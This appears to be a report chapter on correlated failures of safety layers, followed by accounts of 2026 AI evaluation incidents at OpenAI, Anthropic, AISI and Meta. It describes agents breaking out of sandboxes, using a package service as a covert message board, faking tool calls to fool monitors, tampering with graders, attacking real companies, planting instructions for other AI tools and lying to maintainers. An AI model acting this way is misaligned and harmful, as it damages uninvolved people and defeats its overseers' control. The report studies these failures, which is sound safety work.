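It is much less clear how often extra protection backfires. In Sagan's model of shirking, a single guard is 75 per cent effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards provide no protection. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness to 85 per cent of what it was. The force as a whole then improves well beyond Sagan's peak before declining slowly, without collapsing. If the reduction is only to 95 per cent, the force quickly approaches complete effectiveness. Bunn found no public data showing which assumption is right.

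Larger forces also have advantages that Sagan's model leaves out. One traitor could be disastrous in a force of five guards but may make little difference in a force of 20, and a site with more staff can require two people to be present for critical tasks. Guards who expect to win are more likely to stay and fight. Bunn suggested using mock attacks to measure these effects, though he acknowledged that guards who know about an exercise may behave differently than they would in a real attack.

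Other replies were mixed. Yellman (2006) argued that Sagan had overemphasised the dangers of redundancy. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supported the claims about disloyal guards and shirking, but found that overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire. Such a simulation mainly shows what follows from its assumptions. Sagan later said that his exchange with Bunn had made them both realise how little good empirical work there was on threats from insiders, according to a transcript of *Insider Threats* (2017), an event at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation.

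Sagan's argument about shirking applies only to people. Installing a second classifier does not change how the first one works, but the engineer who reads the first one's alerts might become less careful.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use one AI model to check another, which raises Knight and Leveson's question in a new form. Interest in the original question has also revived. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that the cost of writing many versions of a program used to be a major obstacle, and that people have begun experimenting with the approach again now that large language models have made programs much cheaper to produce.

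Researchers can partly measure whether models from different companies provide real diversity. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the public leaderboard Helm, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

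On the Helm leaderboard, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that both got a question wrong would choose the same answer a third of the time if they picked at random. On average, they did so 60 per cent of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42.3 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent expected by chance. Nearly every pair on both leaderboards agreed more often than chance would predict. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

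Models from the same developer agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, while sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the developer mattered more than accuracy. Kim and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Goel and others that used a different measure and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

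The researchers then used some models to grade others. A grader marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake itself, so it generally overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own developer. Evaluators who use a model to monitor an agent's behaviour could have the same problem, because the monitor may miss a dangerous action for the same reason that the agent took it.

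In one simulation, 20 employers each used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interviews, because 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003. In the simulation, about 20 per cent received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap, but multiplying the rejection rates can still be badly misleading when the 20 decisions come from similar models.

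These results do not give a value of β for AI safeguards. The leaderboard figures measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but the reliability of a pair of monitors depends on how often both are wrong. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, so even models with little else in common would tend to agree on them. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from monitoring an agent, and none of the models is recent. Still, the results undermine the assumption that a monitor from a different company is independent. To check, evaluators would need to run both models on the same dangerous examples and count how often both fail.

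### Training methods with the same weaknesses

Protections that developers build into a model through training may also fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for making models behave as intended with seven conditions in which they might fail. In their example, ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated.

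Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. By Dung and Mai's assessment, all three could fail in each of these five conditions:

- the model becomes extremely capable, or its abilities jump suddenly
- the model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims
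- narrow further training, for example on insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it
- good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations

Some combinations are more promising in theory, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that hides its aims. Representation engineering finds and alters the activity inside a model that corresponds to ideas such as honesty. Dung and Mai think that the two techniques cover most of each other's weaknesses, but nobody has shown that they work together in an advanced model. The last condition on the list affects both, as it does every technique except "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

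This analysis rests on the judgement of two researchers, who call it "highly exploratory". They did not estimate how likely any of the failures are, so their table cannot be used to calculate a joint probability. The table also conflicts with the text in places. For example, it marks the technique of iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and collusion, but they write in the text that both could occur. They also leave out monitoring and other controls outside the model, which are the layers that keep a test contained.

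Under this analysis, evaluators who remove a model's classifiers but keep its safety training take a risk if they count each training method as a separate layer. If the model has learned to behave well only in familiar situations, an unusual test could defeat several of these methods at once.

Dung and Mai also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to one that fails less often but shares its weaknesses with other techniques. The beta-factor model shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose a system has one layer that fails on one demand in 100. If developers add a second layer that is equally reliable but shares 10 per cent of its failures with the first, both fail on one demand in 925. If they instead add an independent layer that fails five times as often, both fail on one in 2,000. Even an independent layer that fails on one demand in ten would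 be slightly better than the layer with shared failures.

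## What happened in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation of July 2026?

The models that broke into Hugging Face reached the internet through a service that OpenAI had set up to limit their access to it. OpenAI had deliberately run the test without some of its usual safeguards and was relying on the remaining ones to contain the models. Two of these, the block on internet access and the separation between agents, both depended on that service. About six weeks before the break-in, some OpenAI staff had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.

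### The test and its remaining protections

The paper on ExploitGym came out on 11 May 2026, according to the programmer Simon Willison. ExploitGym has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent (a model that uses software tools over many steps) receives a program with a specified vulnerability and has to exploit it to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. Under the instructions, getting the flag any other way counts as a failure.

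OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and a research model of similar size that it had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things. Only a small number of staff used the research model, and OpenAI did not plan to release it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributed about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack to the research model and 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol.

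The agents worked without classifiers, production system prompts or action review. Wijk and colleagues understood that neither model was a helpful-only version, so both probably kept some of their training to refuse harmful requests. But in its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described both models as having "reduced cyber refusals".

Several protections were still in place. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, and the network blocked direct access to the internet. Agents got software packages from OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog, so that the sandboxes would not have to contact public sites. Agents working on different tasks had no approved way to communicate. A security tool monitored the research network, and on-call staff responded to its alerts.

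### Warnings from May to July

The first signs of trouble came from training runs on fairly ordinary tasks. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a way around the block and tried to make Artifactory fetch the files. This failed, but the agent left a file on Artifactory.

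Four days later another agent needed a protein database file it could not get, so it left a note on Artifactory asking any agent that had the file to upload it. On 13 May other agents began to find such notes and add their own, and Artifactory gradually became a message board.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the board. An internal team noticed this and the messages at around the same time, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

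On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run found a flaw that gave them administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day the monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network. The staff on call traced the scanning to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. They advised that the run did not need to stop.

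The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. This time responders discovered the administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw that had given them administrator rights. By 6 July they had a rebuilt copy running. The rebuild also erased the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders responsible for the response did not know the board existed.

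OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC. At 00:06 the next morning, agents reached a public bug-tracking site through the rebuilt Artifactory.

### The break-in

On 8 July agents started a new message board by writing messages into the names of folders on Artifactory. The next day two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. The network blocked the second agent from reaching the internet directly, so the agent went through Artifactory. Agents also took over an application that somebody outside OpenAI was running on Modal, a cloud computing platform, and used it to reach other sites.

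On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July it found a way to extract a Hugging Face server's secret keys, and that afternoon another agent got the servers to run its commands. In under 13 hours the agents went from running commands in one place to having administrator-level control across several server clusters. By the end they had run code on 41 of the worker programs that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and taken credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging.

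Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the ones coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, but they suspected an outside process had ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing which AI model was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were turning to OpenAI's own systems. On 13 July they had stolen the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator credentials, which let them forge new ones.

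At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of Artifactory's credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and took control of one of the computers hosting Artifactory. On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same attack.

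### How each protection performed

In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI described its benchmarks as running in "a highly isolated environment". It did not mention that its responders had found, sixteen days earlier, that agents had gained administrator control of the package service in that environment.

The sandboxes were too weak for these models, and the two agents broke out of theirs on 9 July. But breaking out was not enough to reach the internet, because the network block still stopped the agent that then tried to connect directly. It was also unnecessary, because other agents reached the internet from inside their sandboxes through Artifactory.

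The block on direct internet access from the sandboxes seems to have held throughout. But Artifactory needed its own internet access to download packages, and OpenAI misjudged this indirect route to the internet. An agent that could get Artifactory to send a request on its behalf did not have to defeat the block.

Using Artifactory was sensible in principle. When one service fetches packages for everyone, engineers have one connection to guard, instead of the thousands created when sandboxes contact public sites themselves. But all the agents shared Artifactory, and according to Wijk and colleagues, it is not designed to hide one user's activity from another, so an agent could discover that others were there just by looking around. Like the loose plates at Fermi 1, this part of the protection became a hazard. When agents learned to misuse Artifactory, OpenAI lost both the internet block and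 the separation between agents at once, which made it a common-cause failure.

The shared credential made this easier. Many research workloads used it to log in to Artifactory, so agents could write on the first message board without exploiting any flaw. On 26 June they used it as a starting point to obtain administrator rights. A shared credential is also awkward to revoke, because revoking it cuts off every workload that relies on it. Responders removed this one from new workloads after the crash, but agents built the second board without logging in.

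OpenAI's monitoring worked better than its response to the alerts. The tool detected the scanning on 27 June within a day of the break-in, and it raised another alert during the July outage. OpenAI has reported no alert between the restart on 7 July and 19 July, although during that time agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and attacked another company. OpenAI also had a monitoring model that reads agents' chain of thought, the text in which they reason through a problem. Until then, it had used this monitoring mainly on models that helped its staff write code, and not on research runs. OpenAI estimates, with the benefit of hindsight, that the version of this monitoring it now runs would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

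People at OpenAI had three chances to recognise the problem: in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. They learned something each time but did not build on what had been learned before. The staff on call in June had identified the message board, but the leaders of a larger response eight days later did not know about it. Those leaders treated the incident as a break-in to one piece of software and fixed the flaws they knew about. That would have been a reasonable way to handle a bug, but the agents were searching for any flaw that would let them out, and they found a different one within hours.

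Erasing the message board could not undo its effects on the research model either. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when agents had the board and unintended internet access through Artifactory. Its agents had no messages to read when the July evaluation started, but they had learned in an environment where such tricks worked.

The models' own training was the last protection. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, but most carried on. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that decided against the attack because it was malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because that would be social engineering. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human,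 and none that tried.

### Why so many agents tried to get out

Containment also had to withstand far more attempts than OpenAI had planned for, partly because of the tasks themselves. No model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

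Some of these tasks probably had no solution. ExploitGym's creators did not always know whether a vulnerability could be exploited, and Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. That would be at least 269 tasks, about 70 more than the number that no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high or models had obtained some flags in unintended ways, which OpenAI's grader would not have detected because it checked only the flag.

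ExploitGym gave agents no credit for reporting that a task was impossible, and they rarely gave up. OpenAI's large reasoning budgets also let some of them keep trying for a long time. The more an agent reasoned, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the message board.

The number of agents also mattered. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands, but only about 1,200 took part in the main message board. Once one agent had posted a working credential or a way onto the internet there, others that might never have found it could use it. The chance that a typical agent escapes is a poor measure of risk when one agent's success can help others escape.

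Training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a simulated social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser had more privileges than it should have, and used them to take control of the computer and change the time. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the test setup to copy the original, then submitted the copy. Both agents received a reward, which made the model more likely to do similar things again.

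OpenAI reviewed the training runs and found that out-of-bounds probing had increased during one run that contributed to the research model. Agents communicated without authorisation at a roughly constant rate, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this grew out of training in which models worked together through an approved tool. It seems plausible that a model rewarded for cooperating through one channel would try another when that channel was missing, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates this cause.

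Some of these pressures had little to do with measuring how well a model can hack. Impossible tasks don't measure a model's ability to exploit software, yet they produced most of the activity on the board. OpenAI could have removed the 198 tasks or tested them separately, but it would then have missed the first model able to solve one of them.

### The outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues are the main source on the agents' behaviour besides OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may not be trustworthy. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and interviewed nine of its researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

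The investigators had two main sets of data. One was 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files, which together made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

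About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. The agents divided up the work, passed notes to successors when their budgets ran low, and developed rules for vetoing each other's actions. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. But they sometimes overwrote each other's work or impersonated one another by mistake.

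Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They describe these agents as often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies, but they could not rule out that it had made the attacking agents' behaviour look better than it was.

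The investigators also worked within limits set by OpenAI. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the causes in training or OpenAI's handling of the incident. They admit that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators also affected their decisions about wording and redactions.

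The published accounts are also not independent of each other. OpenAI's technical report drew on the outside investigation, which relied on data from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also contributed to the 23-page report that Hugging Face published. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent accounts would be, especially on what OpenAI knew and when.

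OpenAI's account and that of Wijk and colleagues are hard to reconcile on the subject of faked tool calls. Agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 of their transcripts, about 7 per cent, though all the cases they noticed were small tests. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different record from the one OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues. If they use the same record, faked calls can mislead a monitor that relies on it.

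### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI initially said that its models were trying to find solutions to ExploitGym. Its technical report similarly describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding or stealing answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

The difference arose because many agents already had the answers. Within hours of starting the main message board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task. But some had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended vulnerability. They believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained any other way.

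So the agents looked for ways to make a false success look real. Some tried to swap the target program for one they could exploit, some to alter their records, and others to tamper with the grader. These efforts led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find the grader's code or records of other runs that would show how the grader behaved.

The investigators had an AI agent analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and records of other agents' attempts could serve either purpose.

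Their explanation still fits the facts better than OpenAI's first one. Agents that already had the correct flag had little to gain by stealing it, and impossible tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. In the summary published alongside its technical report, OpenAI wrote that most agents already had the correct flag and that many continued the attack because of what they believed about the grader. OpenAI also listed looking up solutions online as a primary driver, so the two accounts now differ mainly in emphasis.

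OpenAI's version of the test did not include the second check. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores. The mistake matters to test designers because blocking access to the answers would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

### Which decisions caused the harm

Removing the classifiers probably made the attack possible in the form it took. Wijk and colleagues thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though they did not investigate this. OpenAI's later tests of its production safeguards support this view. Removing the classifiers was still reasonable to test the models' full ability, provided that something else could contain the models.

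The containment was already inadequate before the July test, because agents had reached the internet in May during training runs. OpenAI's research runs often lack production safeguards too, so the May runs do not show what would have happened with classifiers on. A classifier that looks for cyberattacks might have caught an agent probing Artifactory to complete a spreadsheet task, or it might have missed the probing because the assigned task was harmless. Either way, relying on the same containment for a hacking evaluation was a poor choice.

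Training and the design of the test mostly affected how often agents tested the containment boundary. Better containment could have stopped a persistent model with an impossible task, and a less persistent model might never have found the way out. OpenAI had not strengthened its containment to match the added demand from unsolvable tasks, long budgets, the number of agents and a model that had learned to probe its surroundings.

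The restart on 7 July was the decision most directly under OpenAI's control. If OpenAI had kept the evaluations off until it understood how agents had been using Artifactory, this attack on Hugging Face would not have happened, even if other weaknesses remained. The leaders who approved the restart did not have all the facts, which makes their decision easier to understand. But colleagues had seen the message board in May and again in June, so the company had the information it needed. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner based on some of the early signals.

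Most of the damage to OpenAI's own systems resulted from a failure of detection and response. Hugging Face had shut the agents out by 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI's evaluations were still running on 19 July. That day, agents based on a third model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI could have prevented this, even with every classifier off, by stopping the runs after the first theft and clearing out what the agents had left behind.

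Hugging Face had weaknesses of its own, including credentials that users had left in public and unknown flaws in its servers. A criminal could have exploited them too. In July 2026, however, the attackers came from OpenAI's test, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in it or been warned about it.

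## What happened in the other AI evaluation incidents of 2026?

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases, and by the next day it had found three in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. AISI, OpenAI again and Meta soon reported cases of their own. These models could reach the internet without a clever escape because their testers had left a path open, either by mistake or on purpose. Once a model had found that path, little except its own judgement kept it out of other people's computers.

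### Anthropic's break-ins

Anthropic's cases came from capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a flag. Anthropic switched off its classifiers and its usual monitoring for misuse, but the models kept their safety training. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but they did have access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

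Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six in which the model had broken into a real organisation.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, and in all four it attacked the same real company, whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the fictional company without success, then found the real one online. It downloaded users' email addresses, read their data, deleted an account and carried on until it lost access. In all four runs, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this did not lead it to stop in any of them. In two, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

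Claude Mythos 5 read that someone at its fictional target would regularly install a certain Python package, a bundle of ready-made code. No such package existed, so the model set out to publish a malicious one under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to register, and most email services required a phone number. The model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, then found a free email service that didn't require one. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced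 itself that the internet was simulated.

An internal research model lost its target partway through an exercise that shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet it could see was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and downloaded files. Much later, it recognised that the company was real and unrelated to the exercise, and stopped.

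The runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the break-ins at the time. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed them either.

The AI agent Anthropic had used to search the records missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in among them, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally given its target the same network address as another machine, which made the task impossible. The model tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times. During the same run, it found a stranger's machine, gained administrator control with a password from a file, changed the machine's settings and read one person's personal information. Anthropic then scanned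 about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside hacking tests, and found no other case as serious.

### How a false prompt weakened the models' judgement

Safety training can restrain a model only if the model recognises that an action might hurt somebody. Anthropic's prompt made this harder, because a model that believed its network had no internet connection could reasonably assume that any website that responded was part of the exercise, and that a realistic one just showed how thorough the designers had been. At Perpignan, frozen sensors had similarly fed bad data to a protection that otherwise worked.

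Mythos 5 treated the calendar date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79 per cent of these results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about only 1 per cent of them during the run.

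Anthropic has not reported an experiment that removed only the false sentence, so we can't tell how much of the harm that sentence caused. It did replay parts of the runs with other changes. The research model backed off in 5.5 per cent of replays from the point where it had originally stopped. It backed off every time when Anthropic inserted a statement into the model's reasoning that the environment was real, and never when the statement said that the internet was simulated.

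Mythos 5 responded less to the evidence. Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged this possibility in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but the share in which it kept acting outside the sandbox was unchanged at about 45 per cent. When Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet, the model no longer uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

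Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of that made little difference. It was mistaken about what it was allowed to do. It interacted with the real site in about 69 per cent of unmodified replays, in 23 per cent when the site displayed a notice forbidding access, and in none when the operator sent a message prohibiting it. This suggests that a clear list of permitted targets could have prevented the attack.

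Instructions can also lose their effect over a long run. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40 per cent when three of its own turns had followed it.

Some of the models might have stopped if they had been able to. Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where it found its target gone, and gave it a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model used the command every time, within four turns. Opus 4.6 had tried to leave its task without any such encouragement, but its abort command was faulty. That command was also a safeguard, and apparently nobody had checked that it worked.

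The models' mistaken reasoning could also mislead a monitor. After the incidents, Anthropic tested a monitoring model that reads transcripts after a run. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the agent's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcripts and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

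### The AI Security Institute's open connection

AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. In late July, it ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, with the developers' classifiers turned off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI reported none from the other five models, which had 44 runs combined.

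In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found a project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the task. It proposed a change containing malicious code, emailed the project's maintainers under invented names, and hid instructions in a bug report for other people's AI coding tools to follow. When somebody warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and posted a supposedly independent review from a second fake account. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

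The maintainers did not accept the code. A suspicious member of the public ran it in an isolated environment, which the agent could then briefly access. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being alert rather than on a technical barrier.

GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI (2026) reports that the model used a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside services. It also made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, though the setup did not work and there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

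On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reviewing the run within minutes and stopped all the evaluations within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself, and an agent that had not used Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

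AISI's technical report lists five factors that may have contributed, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, including the disabled classifiers, the internet access and the lack of explicit rules about what the agents must not do online. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not, but it did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet.

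AISI's public summary also mentions the models' persistence and the difficulty of the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go out of bounds to solve the task. As in Anthropic's tests, the testers had given a model false information that made harmful actions seem more reasonable. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

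Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when they had open internet access and no classifiers. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits it did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. It also says it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which teaches them to behave as their developers intend, needed explicit prohibitions. In effect, AISI was relying on that training to protect the public and had not tested whether it would work under these conditions.

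### One supplier, several developers

Irregular's tests of models from Anthropic's competitors had also gone wrong. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had reached the internet during a capture-the-flag exercise. The models had been told in their instructions that this was impossible. One model attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site.

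Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security vulnerability after Irregular accidentally left it with internet access. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann named the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited a person familiar with the matter who said it had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta learned of the break-in from Irregular and promised a full report, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. In a letter to Meta that August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned its containment and its process for authorising reduced safeguards.

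According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers invented a company name for an exercise about a malicious employee, but their background check missed a little-known real domain that matched it. The exercise gave models the simulated target's internal addresses, and in nearly all runs the models stayed there. But internet access was on, and in a handful of runs models targeted the real domain, which had weak security.

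The same supplier's mistakes had removed a protection from three competing developers at once, which makes this a common-cause failure. Opus 4.7 found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com" in the real company's system, and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them there.

Irregular described the companies' disclosures as one underlying issue rather than "materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Anthropic's account supports him, because its July cases involved three different exercises and the matching name played a part in only one. Irregular has not published a total number of incidents, so there may be others.

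Irregular also argued that the break-ins were hard to spot because they came late in long runs whose logs were already full of deliberate attacks. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec replied that spotting them was essentially Irregular's job. Although it is hard to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one by its method, traffic to any public address is a warning sign in a test that should have no internet access. Anthropic's later scan began by searching for public network addresses and web addresses.

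### Comparing the incidents

| Test | Safeguards removed | Protection relied on | Assumption that proved false | Who noticed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | Classifiers, production prompts, action review | Sandboxes and network block | The package service offered no way out | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Theft of code and credentials from Hugging Face; break-in at OpenAI |
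| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Classifiers, misuse monitoring | Closed network | The network was closed and the target fictional | Anthropic's July review | Theft of credentials and user data; deleted account |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Classifiers, misuse monitoring | Closed network | The network was closed | Anthropic's July review | Malicious code on 15 systems; access to a firm's database |
| Anthropic, research model | Classifiers, misuse monitoring | Closed network | The network was closed | Anthropic's July review | Break-in at one company; downloaded files |
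| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Production cyber safeguards | Closed network | The network was closed and the abort command worked | Anthropic, seven months later | Administrator access; exposure of one person's data |
| AISI | Classifiers | The models' training | Agents would use the internet only to get tools | AISI's security monitoring | None found |
| OpenAI, at Irregular | Some production safeguards | Closed network | The network was closed and the target fictional | Irregular | Break-in at a real website |
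| Meta, at Irregular | Not public | Closed network | The network was closed | Irregular | Break-in at one company; reported changes to its systems |

The testers made different assumptions, but in most of these tests they could have checked them beforehand by trying to reach a public website from inside the test. OpenAI's ExploitGym needed a more thorough check because its network blocked direct connections. Checking the network would not have helped at AISI, where the connection was meant to be open.

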